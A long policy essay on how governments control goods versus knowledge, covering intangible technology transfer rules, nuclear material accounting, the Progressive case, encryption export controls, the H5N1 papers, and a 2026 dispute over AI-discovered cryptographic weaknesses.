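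Working out how to apply these rules took longer. EU law had covered intangible transfers since 2000, but in 2005 the Council of the European Union's *Export controls on transfers of software and technology by intangible means* was still only a basis for developing guidance for licensing officials. In 2006, Wassenaar members agreed on best practices, in which they described enforcement as crucial to the "credibility and effectiveness" of national controls. But in another statement, they ask governments to control intangible technology only "as far as the scope of their legislation will allow".

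At its July 2025 meeting in Cape Town, the Nuclear Suppliers Group endorsed its own good practices for implementing controls on technical assistance, which its guidelines had already covered for years. The group's *Good Practices* page describes the new document as an overview of practical measures and considerations for limiting unlicensed transfers. Several member governments developed it as advice, so the older qualification about national law still applies.

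### When the person comes to the knowledge

Most of these rules apply when information crosses a border. But a foreign student or employee can learn the same things inside the country, without any export in the ordinary sense. The EU regulation in force when Bromley and Maletta wrote was part of trade policy and could not regulate people's movements, so it covered speech only when somebody described the technology over the telephone. A separate EU measure covered technical assistance that EU residents and companies gave outside the EU for weapons of mass destruction.

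The United States solves the problem with its deemed-export rule, which treats releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the country, including in conversation, as an export to that person's country. For example, Stewart and colleagues write that a company would need an authorisation to give a Brazilian a tour of an American factory that makes controlled items. The rule also applies to "deemed re-exports", in which a company in one foreign country releases American technology to a national of another. A European firm that buys American equipment may therefore have to track its employees' nationalities, but it may not know that the equipment is controlled, because suppliers do not always label it.

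Few other states have followed the American example, partly because of the paperwork. British export controls depend mainly on where the recipient is, and a person's nationality matters only when the rules apply to Britons overseas. To deal with people who come to Britain to study, the government uses the immigration system. Its Academic Technology Approval Scheme, as Stewart and colleagues described it in 2016, worked in several steps:

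- The university gave each course a subject code and told applicants from outside the European Economic Area and Switzerland if they needed a certificate.
- The applicant sent the details of the course to the Foreign Office, which looked for existing links to programmes for weapons of mass destruction and aimed to reply within 20 working days.
- The border agency would not issue a visa for the course without the certificate.
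- The university checked the certificate before enrolling the student, and a student who changed course needed a new one.

A university that failed to check risked losing its ability to sponsor visas. The scheme covered only postgraduate study, but its list of subjects for research degrees was long, ranging from nuclear physics and microbiology to civil engineering, botany and artificial intelligence.

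This kind of vetting can find existing connections, but it cannot predict what a student will do later. Rihab Taha, who led Iraq's biological weapons programme in the late 1980s, had studied at the University of East Anglia in England, where she worked mainly on plant diseases. Bromley and Maletta say it is unclear whether Iraq sent her to acquire the expertise or found a use for it afterwards. If she had no link to a weapons programme when she applied, a check for existing links would have found nothing.

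Other European countries take different approaches, and some have met legal obstacles. France requires people of any nationality to have security clearance to work in certain protected fields and restricted areas. Dutch courts found that screening students by nationality was discriminatory unless an international legal obligation required it. Because of UN sanctions, the Netherlands could screen students with a plausible link to North Korea's nuclear programme, but it could not do the same for countries of concern that were not under such sanctions.

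### An email, a shared server and a visiting engineer

When a British company ships a listed machine to a customer abroad, it has to declare the shipment, and customs officers can stop it. If an employee emails the customer the manufacturing drawings instead, the first check is whether someone at the company recognises them as controlled technology. If nobody does, no official hears about them. Idiart describes a general shift in France and the United States from government checks before export towards checks afterwards, with exporters classifying their own technology. This relieves governments of much of the work and leaves companies to take the blame when something goes wrong.

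If the company applies for an individual licence, a licensing officer can examine the proposed transfer much as they would the export of a machine. But the company may hold an open licence, which allows many transfers without separate applications, so the officer does not review the particular email. Britain has open licences for some dual-use and military technology, and it considers a company's record with individual licences before issuing an open one.

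Stewart and colleagues note that officials cannot readily detect electronic information when an employee sends it across the border, and that signals intelligence agencies do not typically monitor companies' compliance with export law. Inspectors are left with the company's own record of the transfer, which British law requires it to keep. They ask for these records on compliance visits, as a former government inspector explained in the Institute of Export & International Trade's *Export control compliance experts answer your questions on intangible technology transfers*. They can compare the records with the terms of the licence, but an email that nobody recorded is much harder to find, and Bromley and Maletta warn that inspectors may struggle to tell whether a company has falsified its records.

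The company also needs a licence to read the drawings aloud over the telephone, or to describe the relevant part closely enough to achieve much the same result, according to the law firm Fieldfisher's summary, *Updated UK guidance on export controls on technology*. However, a call may leave even less evidence than an email.

Now suppose the company puts the drawings on a shared server and gives the customer a password. Cloud services move files between countries according to cost and demand, so the company may not know where its data is. Governments disagreed in 2018 about which event to control. Germany treated moving controlled technology to a server outside the EU as an export, and said that giving access to users outside the EU might also need a licence. Britain ignored the server's location and went by the location of the person opening the file. The Netherlands did the same if the server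 was secure, and expected companies to use end-to-end encryption.

The British approach is a closer control on knowledge, since people abroad learn nothing from a file they cannot open. It also depends on knowing who opened the file. A server can log every download, which may give an inspector better evidence than emails would. Italian law requires exporters to use secure and trackable access procedures. But Dutch customs officials doubted that they could verify a company's security claims or detect false data. Cloud providers often refuse responsibility for the export status of their customers' files. Canadian regulators have begun to examine transfers through cloud services more closely, according to Mondaq's *Export compliance for Canadian aerospace and defence*.

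Export licensing also does not prevent theft. Stewart and colleagues therefore proposed that any company holding controlled technology electronically should meet a basic security standard, whether or not it exports. They suggested adapting an existing standard, such as the one for payment card data. This would shift part of the control from approving transfers to protecting stored knowledge.

Finally, suppose the customer sends an engineer to spend two weeks at the British factory learning how to make the machine's most difficult part. If the factory were in the United States, the company would need to consider the deemed-export rule before the visit. In Britain, a conversation inside the country ordinarily needs no export licence, although controls apply if the technology's end use relates to a programme for weapons of mass destruction. A visa officer might see the engineer's name, employer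 and reason for travelling, but no visa or licensing officer is in the room when an instructor corrects the engineer's technique, and there may be no document to inspect afterwards. Taking home a laptop that contains the drawings is an export, but the engineer can take the skill home without passing through any control.

Bromley and Maletta judge illicit transfers made in person to be even harder to detect than electronic ones, and they are also harder to audit. The penalties can be severe when a government does learn of one. In 2009, an American court sentenced a retired university professor to four years in prison for arms export violations involving a Chinese citizen. Stewart and colleagues describe what appears to be the same case, in which an American academic gave a Chinese student access to controlled information and presented findings from controlled research while in China. A prison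 sentence may deter other academics, but it cannot undo the transfer, and convictions don't show how many similar transfers went unnoticed.

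## Why goods are easier to control than knowledge

Customs officers can inspect a machine, and the exporting government can later ask for it back. Neither is possible with the skill that a visiting engineer takes home. Other differences favour controls on goods, such as how easily inspectors can count them and how few companies make them. Some of these advantages are weaker than they look, and they are much stronger for nuclear goods than for biological ones.

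### Counting nuclear material

Someone can share a document and still have it, which isn't possible with a kilogram of plutonium. Acton explains in *On the Regulation of Dual-Use Nuclear Technology* (2016) that the mass of any uranium or plutonium isotope stays constant except inside a reactor. The uranium-235 that enters an enrichment plant must therefore equal the amount in its product and waste, and inspectors can audit the plant by comparing these amounts. An audit of secret documents would be far less useful, because someone who copies a file leaves the original in place.

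The Department of Energy's *Material Unaccounted for* sets out the equation that inspectors use:

MUF = (PB + X − Y) − PE

MUF is the material unaccounted for. PB is the opening stock, X is receipts and other increases, Y is shipments and other decreases, and PE is the stock that staff measure at the end of the period. In an invented example, a plant starts the year with 120 kg of plutonium, receives 400 kg and ships 390 kg. Its books show that 130 kg should remain. If staff measure 127 kg, MUF is 3 kg.

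If the plant stores its plutonium as separate, countable items, MUF should be zero, and inspectors should investigate any other result. But a plant that processes material as liquid or powder will almost never get exactly zero, because instruments are imperfect and some material sticks to the equipment. The IAEA's safeguards glossary lists the measurement error expected when such a plant balances its material accounts: 0.2 per cent for uranium enrichment, 1 per cent for plutonium reprocessing and 25 per cent for a separate waste store. A 1 per cent error on the 400 kg the invented plant received would be 4 kg, so measurement error alone could easily explain the missing 3 kg.

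In a large plant, the same percentage covers much more plutonium. Lyman (2005), in *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?*, revisits a 1990 estimate by Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Miller considered the reprocessing plant at Rokkasho in Japan, which would extract plutonium from used reactor fuel. The smallest loss that accounting could reliably detect was:

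E = 3.29 × δ × A

Here δ is the relative measurement error and A is the amount of plutonium that passes through the plant between stocktakes. The factor of 3.29 gives inspectors a 95 per cent chance of detecting a real loss while limiting the chance of a false alarm to 5 per cent. With a 1 per cent error and one stocktake a year, E came to 246 kg. The IAEA's goal was to detect a loss of 8 kg, the amount from which it cannot rule out that someone could make a bomb. Inspectors might have noticed a loss of 100 kg, but they could not have relied on doing so. Under the same formula, monthly stocktakes would reduce E to about 20 kg, which is still more than twice the goal.

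Miller's estimate remains untested in commercial operation because Rokkasho's completion has been postponed repeatedly, according to nuclear-news' *Japan aims to increase its reliance on nuclear power, but headwinds remain* (2026). But an older and smaller plant at Tokai shows how long a discrepancy can last. In January 2003 Japanese officials said that the plant, which opened in 1977, had extracted 206 kg less plutonium than it should have. Three months later the government cut the figure to 59 kg and blamed a calculation error, according to The Japan Times' *Tokai plutonium removal figures revised* (2003). It attributed the remaining 59 kg to waste and radioactive decay, though Lyman doubted that anyone could know those amounts so precisely. The IAEA remained confident that nobody had diverted any material, according to UN News' *Nuclear material in Japan incorrectly measured in past, IAEA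 confirms*.

Sometimes staff can find the missing material. By 1994 a plutonium fuel factory at Tokai had a discrepancy of about 69 kg, which the operator attributed to powder stuck inside the equipment. Instruments could measure the powder only to within about 15 per cent, or 10 kg, so the IAEA wanted the operator to open the equipment and remove the powder. The operator resisted until a campaign group made the dispute public. The operator then spent $100 million on cleaning and replacing equipment, and reduced the discrepancy to less than 10 kg. Accounting also gave the first warning of a leak at Thorp, a British reprocessing plant, where solution containing about 190 kg of plutonium had escaped from a pipe, but the warning came eight months after the leak began.

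Acton concludes that inspectors can offer only statistical confidence that no material is missing, and notes that people often compare safeguards to a burglar alarm rather than a lock. Accounting also covers only the material a state declares, so it cannot by itself reveal a secret plant. To find one, inspectors use other methods, such as testing dust and soil for traces of nuclear material. Even with a 1 per cent error, inspectors can calculate roughly how much material might be missing, whereas a security officer guarding a secret design cannot calculate how many copies exist.

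### How few suppliers there are

Buyers of complete nuclear plants have few alternatives if a supplier refuses them. When Acton wrote, only 15 states had enrichment or reprocessing plants, and companies from seven countries sold power reactors internationally. Even the United States and France used URENCO's centrifuges in their enrichment plants, under "black box" terms that denied them access to the technology. Acton estimated that a state would need at least a few hundred million dollars to develop enrichment on a meaningful scale, even with stolen designs and parts. Complete enrichment plants are therefore a good example of a physical chokepoint, a material or piece of equipment that a project needs and few suppliers make.

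Few companies are willing to sell whole plants, but the parts are much easier to find. About 110 states could make at least some of the non-nuclear components that nuclear facilities use. Pakistan, Iran and North Korea still built their own plants, using stolen URENCO technology. A chokepoint can also weaken over time, since any state that learns to make the equipment can sell it to others, as Khan's network did.

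Biological programmes have many more possible suppliers. Harris's *Concluding Observations*, the closing chapter of an American Academy of Arts and Sciences comparison of dual-use technologies, counts more than 125 pathogens and toxins and nine categories of equipment on the Australia Group's lists. Laboratories and companies in many countries keep or make these items for ordinary work. A refusal from one supplier therefore matters less, and the group's members have to coordinate across a much larger market.

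### Repeated purchases and repeated chances to leak

Every new weapons programme needs its own material and machines. If it cannot make them at home, it has to import them, usually in many shipments, and each shipment gives officials another chance to notice. Knowledge has to leak only once for any number of programmes to use it.

Suppose, for illustration, that a programme needs 60 shipments from abroad and officials have a 5 per cent chance of detecting each one. If the chances are independent, the probability that all 60 get through is 0.95⁶⁰, or about 5 per cent, so officials have about a 95 per cent chance of detecting at least one.

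Now suppose that 100 people know a secret and each has a 0.1 per cent chance of leaking it in any year. Over 30 years, that makes 3,000 chances of a leak, and the probability that nobody leaks the secret is 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, which is also about 5 per cent. In both cases repetition turns a small probability into a large one, which helps a government find shipments but makes it harder to keep a secret.

In practice, the chances are not independent. If licensing officers trust a buyer's front company, they may approve all 60 orders for the same mistaken reason. Suppose half of all programmes have such good cover that officials never detect their shipments, while the other half face a 10 per cent chance of detection on each shipment. The average is still 5 per cent per shipment, but the chance of catching a programme falls from 95 per cent to about 50 per cent. Leaks can cluster in the same way. If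 half of all secrets are held by groups in which nobody ever leaks, and members of the other groups are twice as likely to leak, about half of all secrets survive 30 years.

Detection may also come too late. In the original model, there is a 60 per cent chance that the first ten shipments all get through, and those might matter most. Even early detection achieves little unless governments act on it. The model also treats every leak as harmful, although some reach nobody who can use them. But a government that finds one shipment can still stop later ones, whereas it cannot recall a secret that has reached a rival.

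### Copying and rediscovery

In the RAND report *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, Vermeer (2024) points out that failures of nuclear secrecy were irreversible. A determined state could also reach the same knowledge through its own research. In 1970 a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, judged that classified information was unlikely to stay secure for five years and might well become known to others within one. According to FAS's *Frederick Seitz and the 1970 Task Force on Secrecy*, the panel thought the government could usefully reduce the amount of scientific and technical information it classified by perhaps 90 per cent. It also suggested that the United States might gain more than it lost from complete openness, but considered that impractical at the time.

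The panel was judging technical secrets in general, but a weapons laboratory, Lawrence Livermore, had already tested rediscovery more directly. For the Nth Country Experiment, which ran from 1964 to 1967, it asked a few young physicists to design a nuclear weapon using only unclassified sources. The name referred to the worry that an unknown number of further countries might get the bomb. Supervisors communicated with the physicists only in writing, to avoid giving hints through facial expressions. According to the National Security Archive (2025), which has published declassified records of the project, the physicists produced a credible design in about three years.

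The experiment suggests that by the 1960s secrecy could delay a capable government's designers but probably not stop them. It does not show that just anyone could have succeeded using published sources. The physicists could use the laboratory's computers, and unlike the wartime scientists, they knew from the start that a bomb was possible. James Frank, the weapons designer who edited the report, doubted that any three physicists could have done it, because these were in the top quarter of American physics PhDs.

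The physicists also stopped at a design, so the experiment did not test whether they had the tacit knowledge to build what they had drawn. Frank told officials that most technical people thought understanding was much harder to transfer than blueprints. The physicists also did not have to obtain fissile material, which the National Security Archive considers the most significant barrier to proliferation. The Archive still thinks design information deserves special protection, and the government has kept most of the experiment's technical findings secret for nearly sixty years. This secrecy may help against less capable groups, even if a well-funded state could work out the same things.

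### What restrictions cost

Governments that keep knowledge secret have to pay for background checks, secure buildings and staff to classify documents. According to a history hosted by FAS, security programmes can also slow the research they protect. Restrictions on knowledge can affect anyone who teaches, publishes or collaborates in a field, including people who will never buy an item on a control list. In the United States, they also raise free speech questions, as American controls on cryptography did.

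A supplier can attach conditions to a reactor more easily than to knowledge. It can sell the reactor, require safeguards and withhold further fuel if the buyer breaks its promises, but once it has taught reactor physics, it has much less to withhold. Promises of civilian cooperation are a less convincing reason for controlling goods more than knowledge. Article IV of the NPT covers equipment as well as information, so a supplier that refuses to sell a reactor also invites complaints that it has broken the treaty's bargain.

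Controls on goods burden few legitimate buyers only when the goods have few civilian uses, so the case for controls depends on which goods they cover. Most factories will never need a gas centrifuge, so licensing centrifuges inconveniences very few businesses. Controls on fermenters affect many more legitimate buyers, and general-purpose computers would be harder still to license.

### What comparisons with other technologies show

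Harris compares nuclear, biological and information technology, and places them on a line from most to least governable:

| | Nuclear | Biological | Information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin | Military | Civilian | Civilian |
| Materials and equipment | A few key materials, difficult and costly to make | Many agents and several types of equipment | Nothing beyond ordinary computers |
| Who has them | A small number of states | Laboratories and companies in many countries | Almost everyone |
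| Civilian uses | Limited, mainly energy and research | Extensive | Unlimited |
| Scope for control | Greatest | Intermediate | Least |

Harris argues that the development of cyber weapons is nearly impossible to govern because it lacks chokepoints. Some work on nuclear weapons poses the same problem. Inspectors can detect traces of work with nuclear material, but work on a weapon's non-nuclear parts has no obvious signature.

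The ranking fits the idea that physical chokepoints make control possible, but three cases are too few to show how much of the difference comes from the goods. The three technologies also differ in other ways. Governments have run or closely supervised nuclear industries from the beginning, and everyone has known since Hiroshima what the weapons can do. Many governments also want to keep using cyber weapons themselves.

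Vermeer compares nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering, and asks what each implies for AI. Controls on nonphysical assets, such as information and software, are "often necessary but not sufficient", and effective control systems mostly focus on physical assets. Of the four technologies, only encryption had no physical assets that governments could usefully control, and Vermeer treats the American attempt to restrict it as a cautionary tale.

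Vermeer describes three possibilities for AI. If AI poses serious risks, takes substantial resources to acquire and depends on physical assets that governments can monitor, parts of the nuclear model might suit it. If the risks are small, governments could leave most decisions to private bodies, as they did with the internet. If AI is dangerous but easy to develop on ordinary computers, hardware controls may fail, and governments might do better to build shared norms among researchers, like those biologists developed for genetic engineering. Vermeer is wary of any policy that depends heavily on stopping the spread of software or model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model.

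The genetic engineering case complicates the argument. In the 1970s, scientists worldwide voluntarily paused certain experiments while they agreed on safety rules. In 2018, a Chinese scientist announced the first babies with edited genomes, in violation of Chinese regulations and despite public warnings from other scientists. Governments could regulate the laboratories and biological material in both cases, so having something physical to control did not determine the outcome. Vermeer thinks agreement among researchers mattered a great deal and had become much weaker by 2018. The encryption controls also lost support before they collapsed. Physical assets can make enforcement easier, but a government still needs enough people to accept the rules.

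### What states and industries would accept

Governments may have chosen to control goods more for political reasons than technical ones. The IAEA historian Röhrlich argues in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* that states adopted the instruments they could agree on, even when others would have been more reliable. Harris describes commercial pressure from countries that export reactors, which have opposed tighter conditions on sales, and from American biotechnology and pharmaceutical companies, which opposed on-site inspections during failed talks on how to verify the Biological Weapons Convention.

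Acton's account of nuclear security is stronger evidence that controls don't depend only on a material's physical properties. The NPT requires non-nuclear-weapon states to accept international inspections, which are meant to stop their governments from diverting material to weapons. Protection against theft, however, relies on a mix of national rules and mostly non-binding agreements. A kilogram of plutonium is equally easy to weigh in both cases, so its physical properties cannot explain the difference. Acton suggests that the difference exists partly because a comprehensive security treaty would probably have required both superpowers to open their own nuclear activities to outside scrutiny.

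However, commercial interests alone do not explain why the regimes concentrate on goods. A company loses money when its government refuses an export licence, but usually loses nothing when a university has to restrict a lecture. If exporters had set the rules, we would expect them to be stricter for lectures than for machines. The Acheson-Lilienthal report also identified uranium as the best place for control in 1946, before there was a civilian nuclear industry to protect. It seems more likely that the properties of goods determined which controls could work, while politics determined which of these governments adopted and how strictly they applied them.

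If that is right, controls on goods should work best when:

- a project cannot do without the item, and has no easy substitute;
- few suppliers make the item, and their governments agree to refuse the same buyers;
- a buyer would need years to learn to make it at home;
- inspectors can count the item or detect its use, with errors smaller than the amount that matters;
- a programme needs many shipments, and officials do not make the same mistake about all of them;
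- legitimate users are few enough for officials to check without disrupting ordinary trade;
- governments are willing to act on a warning while there is still time.

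## What happened when governments tried to control knowledge itself

Governments have often tried to restrict knowledge, through courts, licensing offices and scientific journals. Some of these restrictions collapsed within months, while others have lasted since the 1940s.

### The Progressive case

In March 1979 the American government went to court to stop *The Progressive*, a small political magazine in Wisconsin, from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The journalist Howard Morland had compiled the article from published sources, interviews and tours of weapons plants. The government argued that the public sources did not matter. Under the Atomic Energy Act's rules on restricted data, information about weapons design can be secret from the moment a private citizen works it out, a principle lawyers call "born secret".

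In *United States v. Progressive*, Judge Robert Warren doubted that the article was a do-it-yourself guide to the hydrogen bomb, because building one takes a large industrial base. But he thought the article might help a medium-sized country develop one faster, and that a mistaken ruling against the government "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all". He issued a preliminary injunction against publication on 26 March 1979.

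The injunction bound the magazine, but other people could reach the same conclusions. While the case continued, a researcher for the American Civil Liberties Union found weapons reports on the open shelves of the Los Alamos library, where officials had declassified them by mistake. Charles Hansen, a programmer who studied nuclear weapons as a hobby, wrote a long letter on the subject to a senator and sent copies to newspapers. The *Madison Press Connection* printed it on 16 September. The government abandoned the case the next day, and *The Progressive* ran Morland's article in its November issue.

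The restriction had lasted about six months. It drew national attention to an article in a small magazine, and by suing, the government signalled that Morland had got something important right. The appeals court dismissed the case without deciding whether the injunction was constitutional, so the higher courts have still not ruled on whether the government can suppress what a private citizen works out independently.

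### Export controls on encryption

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Governments did most of the work on it until the 1970s, when university researchers began publishing important results. The National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, looked for ways to slow the researchers down. In 1981 a panel convened by the American Council on Education recommended that cryptographers voluntarily send their papers to the NSA before publication. Many did, but they were free to ignore the agency's advice.

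The export rules had more force. The government classed most encryption software as a munition, so companies needed a licence to sell it abroad. By the early 1990s it readily approved mass-market software only if the keys were no longer than 40 bits. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, and each extra bit doubles the number. In August 1995 Damien Doligez, a researcher in France, tried enough of them to break a message from the export version of Netscape's browser, using about 120 workstations for eight days. A 56-bit key has 65,536 times as many values, but in 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that found one in under three days.

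Customers abroad could get strong encryption without buying American software, because the methods were in textbooks. In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program with strong encryption, and it soon reached other countries over the internet. Federal prosecutors investigated him for about three years and closed the case in January 1996 without bringing charges. The export rules also treated printed code more leniently than the same code on a disk, so PGP's publisher could lawfully export books containing the source code of a later version. In 1997 volunteers in Europe scanned the books and rebuilt the program.

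Congress had asked the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, to study the policy. The council's 1996 report, *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society*, found that the controls had hurt security at home. Many companies did not want to sell a strong version in America and a weak one abroad, so Americans often got weaker products too. The committee thought the controls affected a market worth at least a few hundred million dollars a year and expected that figure to grow. It concluded that the advantages of wider use of encryption outweighed the disadvantages. Most of the members had received classified briefings, so it is harder to dismiss their judgement as uninformed about the intelligence agencies' concerns.

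The committee still wanted the government to relax the controls gradually instead of abolishing them. It found that they had slowed the spread of strong encryption and given intelligence agencies time to adjust. They had worked best on American products with encryption built in, and worst on standalone software. The controls could have this effect because a few American companies supplied much of the world's software, and the government could threaten them with penalties even though it could not control the mathematics.

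That support eroded in the late 1990s. Companies complained that they were losing sales to foreign competitors, and members of Congress proposed bills to loosen the rules. In 1999 a federal appeals panel ruled for Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician who wanted to publish encryption code, and held that the licensing rules unconstitutionally restrained speech. The court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, but in January 2000 the government changed the rules to let companies export retail encryption products with keys of any length to most buyers after a technical review.

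The policy was still making people less safe fifteen years after it ended. In 2015 researchers showed that attackers could trick many browsers and servers into using weak "export-grade" keys, because developers had never removed support for them.

### The H5N1 influenza papers

The encryption controls applied to methods that people around the world already used. In 2011 the American government had a chance to act before publication, while only a few people had the knowledge. Ron Fouchier's laboratory in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Wisconsin had each made altered H5N1 bird flu viruses that could spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists use as a model for human influenza. The American government had helped fund both projects. The teams submitted their papers to *Science* and *Nature*.

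In December 2011 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the American government, recommended that the journals publish the general findings but leave out details that could help someone repeat the work. The board had no power to compel them. In January influenza researchers announced a voluntary 60-day pause on such experiments, but it lasted about a year.

Public health officials and other laboratories had good reasons to want the missing details, for instance to recognise dangerous changes in viruses circulating among birds. Sharing the details with them would have meant deciding who qualified in dozens of countries, then trusting all of them not to pass the details on. American officials did not find a workable way to do this. Participants at a World Health Organization meeting in February favoured publishing the papers in full after a delay.

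In March 2012 the board reviewed revised versions and reversed itself, supporting Kawaoka's paper unanimously and Fouchier's by 12 votes to 6. The revisions had clarified the results, including that the Rotterdam virus did not kill ferrets that caught it through the air, and the board gave more weight to sharing information between countries. The split vote showed that informed people could read the same manuscript and disagree about whether it was dangerous. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May and *Science* published Fouchier's in June, so the restriction had lasted between four and six months.

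The Dutch government treated sending the Rotterdam manuscript to an American journal as an export of controlled technology. Fouchier applied for a licence under protest and received one in April 2012. His employer, the Erasmus Medical Center, then went to court, arguing that the exemptions for basic research and public-domain information covered the paper. A district court disagreed in September 2013, reasoning that the work had a practical aim and that the researchers had produced something new, even where they used published methods. In 2015 an appeals court set the ruling aside on procedural grounds, without deciding how far the exemptions reach.

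After the dispute, the American government scrutinized experiments more closely before they began. In October 2014 it paused new funding for certain work that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous, and it lifted the pause in 2017 when it adopted a new review process. A funding agency can refuse a grant without censoring anyone, and it has to watch only a limited number of laboratories. It has much less influence over research it does not fund.

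### Secrets that lasted

Looking only at famous disputes makes secrecy seem weaker than it is, because successful secrecy does not make news. The American government has kept much of its information on nuclear weapons design classified since the 1940s. From 1946 to 1954, the United States followed a broader policy, which Acton calls "develop and deny", of refusing to transfer any nuclear technology. The narrower secrecy that followed imposed far less on everyone else, which is probably one reason it survived.

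Tacit knowledge may have helped too. MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, interviewed American weapons designers and argued that their work depended on judgement learned from colleagues and from tests. They noted that later programmes were not generally faster than the first, even when they had inside information. The United States took about three years from the start of the Manhattan Project, and the Soviet Union took four from the start of its postwar crash programme, despite its spies. Britain took more than five from its decision to build a bomb, although British scientists had worked at Los Alamos. The comparison is rough, since the wartime project had enormous resources and the others had to find uranium and build plants. Still, if documents were most of the problem, the latecomers would probably have gained more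 time.

Secrecy about uranium enrichment has a more mixed record. In 1960 the United States persuaded West Germany and the Netherlands to classify their research on gas centrifuges, some of which was already public. Classification did not prevent the theft of centrifuge designs in the 1970s. Kemp (2012), in *The End of Manhattan*, also argues that small teams in several countries developed basic centrifuges with modest resources, which makes the technology hard to keep secret for long.

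Laser enrichment has been harder to master. According to Acton, the American programme spent more than $2 billion over 27 years before its operator gave up in 1999. General Electric later acquired the rights to Silex, an Australian laser process, and its joint venture with Hitachi applied to build a commercial plant. Acton doubted that anyone had seriously examined whether the company could keep the classified details secret for decades, or whether a profitable plant would inspire other states to develop laser enrichment. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission checked how the company handled classified information and left the wider risks to the rest of the government, which did not assess them. The company's own study of those risks was reportedly seven pages long, including three pages of author biographies.

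It is hard to say how much proliferation this secrecy prevented. Fissile material has been scarce throughout the period, so a group that lacked both a design and plutonium would have failed even if it had obtained the design. Secrecy probably added time and uncertainty for programmes that could not easily find things out for themselves.

### Paying scientists to stay

When the Soviet Union collapsed, thousands of people who knew how to make weapons suddenly had little or no pay. Classification could do little to stop them from accepting offers abroad, so Western governments tried to give them a reason to stay. The International Science and Technology Center opened in Moscow in 1994, with American, European and Japanese money, and paid former weapons scientists to do civilian research. A similar centre opened in Ukraine. The US Department of Energy ran a separate programme, Initiatives for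 Proliferation Prevention, meant to lead to commercial jobs.

The best evidence that grants changed scientists' intentions comes from *Russian Scientists and Rogue States* (Ball and Gerber, 2005), a survey of 602 Russian physicists, chemists and biologists. About a fifth said they would consider working in a country such as North Korea, Iran, Syria or Iraq. Scientists with Western grants were less willing to go. But people who say they would consider moving may never do so, and the scientists who won grants may already have had better prospects at home.

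Audits of the Energy Department's programme were less encouraging. In 1999 the GAO found that only 37 per cent of the money spent had reached institutes in the former Soviet Union, while American laboratories had received about half. In 2007 it examined payments to about 6,450 scientists on 97 projects and found that more than half of the scientists had not claimed experience with weapons of mass destruction. Officials at some institutes told the auditors that the grants helped them recruit and keep younger scientists. The programme may therefore have helped sustain the expertise it was supposed to redirect.

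The programmes may still have worked. The feared mass departure of weapons scientists did not happen, but Russia's economy recovered, its security services watched the scientists, and many of them may never have wanted to leave. Nobody knows what would have happened without the grants. The approach did at least suit the problem in the early 1990s, because much of what these scientists knew was tacit, many of them worked at known institutes, and a salary gave them something to lose.

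### The dispute over AI and cryptography in 2026

In July 2026, *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described two new attacks that Anthropic researchers had found with an AI model. One significantly weakened HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. The other worked on a simplified form of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither affected any system in use, so publishing them gave criminals nothing to exploit.

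*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the government they were making much faster progress than expected on the mathematics behind encryption. The companies had not broken encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. The Trump administration asked them to pause. Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China would steal the work.

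In Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters report, two unnamed sources said all three companies had paused at the NSA's request, and one said Anthropic had been on hold since October. VandeHei, however, found it unclear whether all the companies had complied.

On 2 December American agencies made part of the matter public, saying in a joint statement that the discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). The NSA urged the operators of the government's most sensitive networks to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers. Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The companies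 said they had reported the weaknesses to the government and restricted access to them, and would not publish their methods. They were also adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks, but they did not mention a pause.

The NSA is considering going further, according to the sources in Geo News. It has shown companies proposals that would require security clearances for sensitive work and give the agency a first look at significant findings. The 1981 scheme also gave the agency an early look, but it was voluntary and covered papers researchers had already written. It is unclear whether the new proposals would be binding or who would enforce them. Clearances would be awkward for companies that employ experts from many countries, and one source said some foreign cryptographers might lose access to their own work.

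Shafi Goldwasser, a Turing Award-winning cryptographer at MIT, accepts part of the government's case. Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, supports careful disclosure when a discovery threatens systems that people use, because defenders need time to respond. But she opposes slowing the research itself. Nobody can assume that mathematical discoveries will stay within one country or a handful of companies, and cryptographers trust a system because many people have tried and failed to break it. The security expert Christopher Soghoian likewise told Reuters, "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math." Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, so she has a commercial interest in the subject, though her argument is common among cryptographers.

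OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, took the opposing view on a podcast, saying that code-breaking is a special case in which the government is right to decide who sees what and when. His view has some merit, since a company cannot lose a discovery it has not made, and VandeHei notes that AI companies are largely responsible for policing their own security. But a pause also delays the warnings that researchers could give defenders. Two companies found weaknesses separately, which suggests that a third could do the same, though their statement does not specify whether they found the same ones. Every rival could also learn from the public warnings, which defenders needed, that there were weaknesses to find.

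### Which controls lasted

| Case | What the government restricted | Who held it | How long it lasted | Main cost | Why it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Progressive* | An account of how a hydrogen bomb works | A journalist, and others who could work it out | About 6 months | Censorship, and publicity for the article | A newspaper printed a similar account |
| Encryption exports | Products with strong encryption | Companies and programmers in many countries | From the 1970s to 2000 | Lost sales and weaker security | Business, courts and Congress turned against it |
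| H5N1 papers | Experimental details | Two laboratories, and reviewers and officials | 4 to 6 months | Delayed publication | The advisory board reversed itself |
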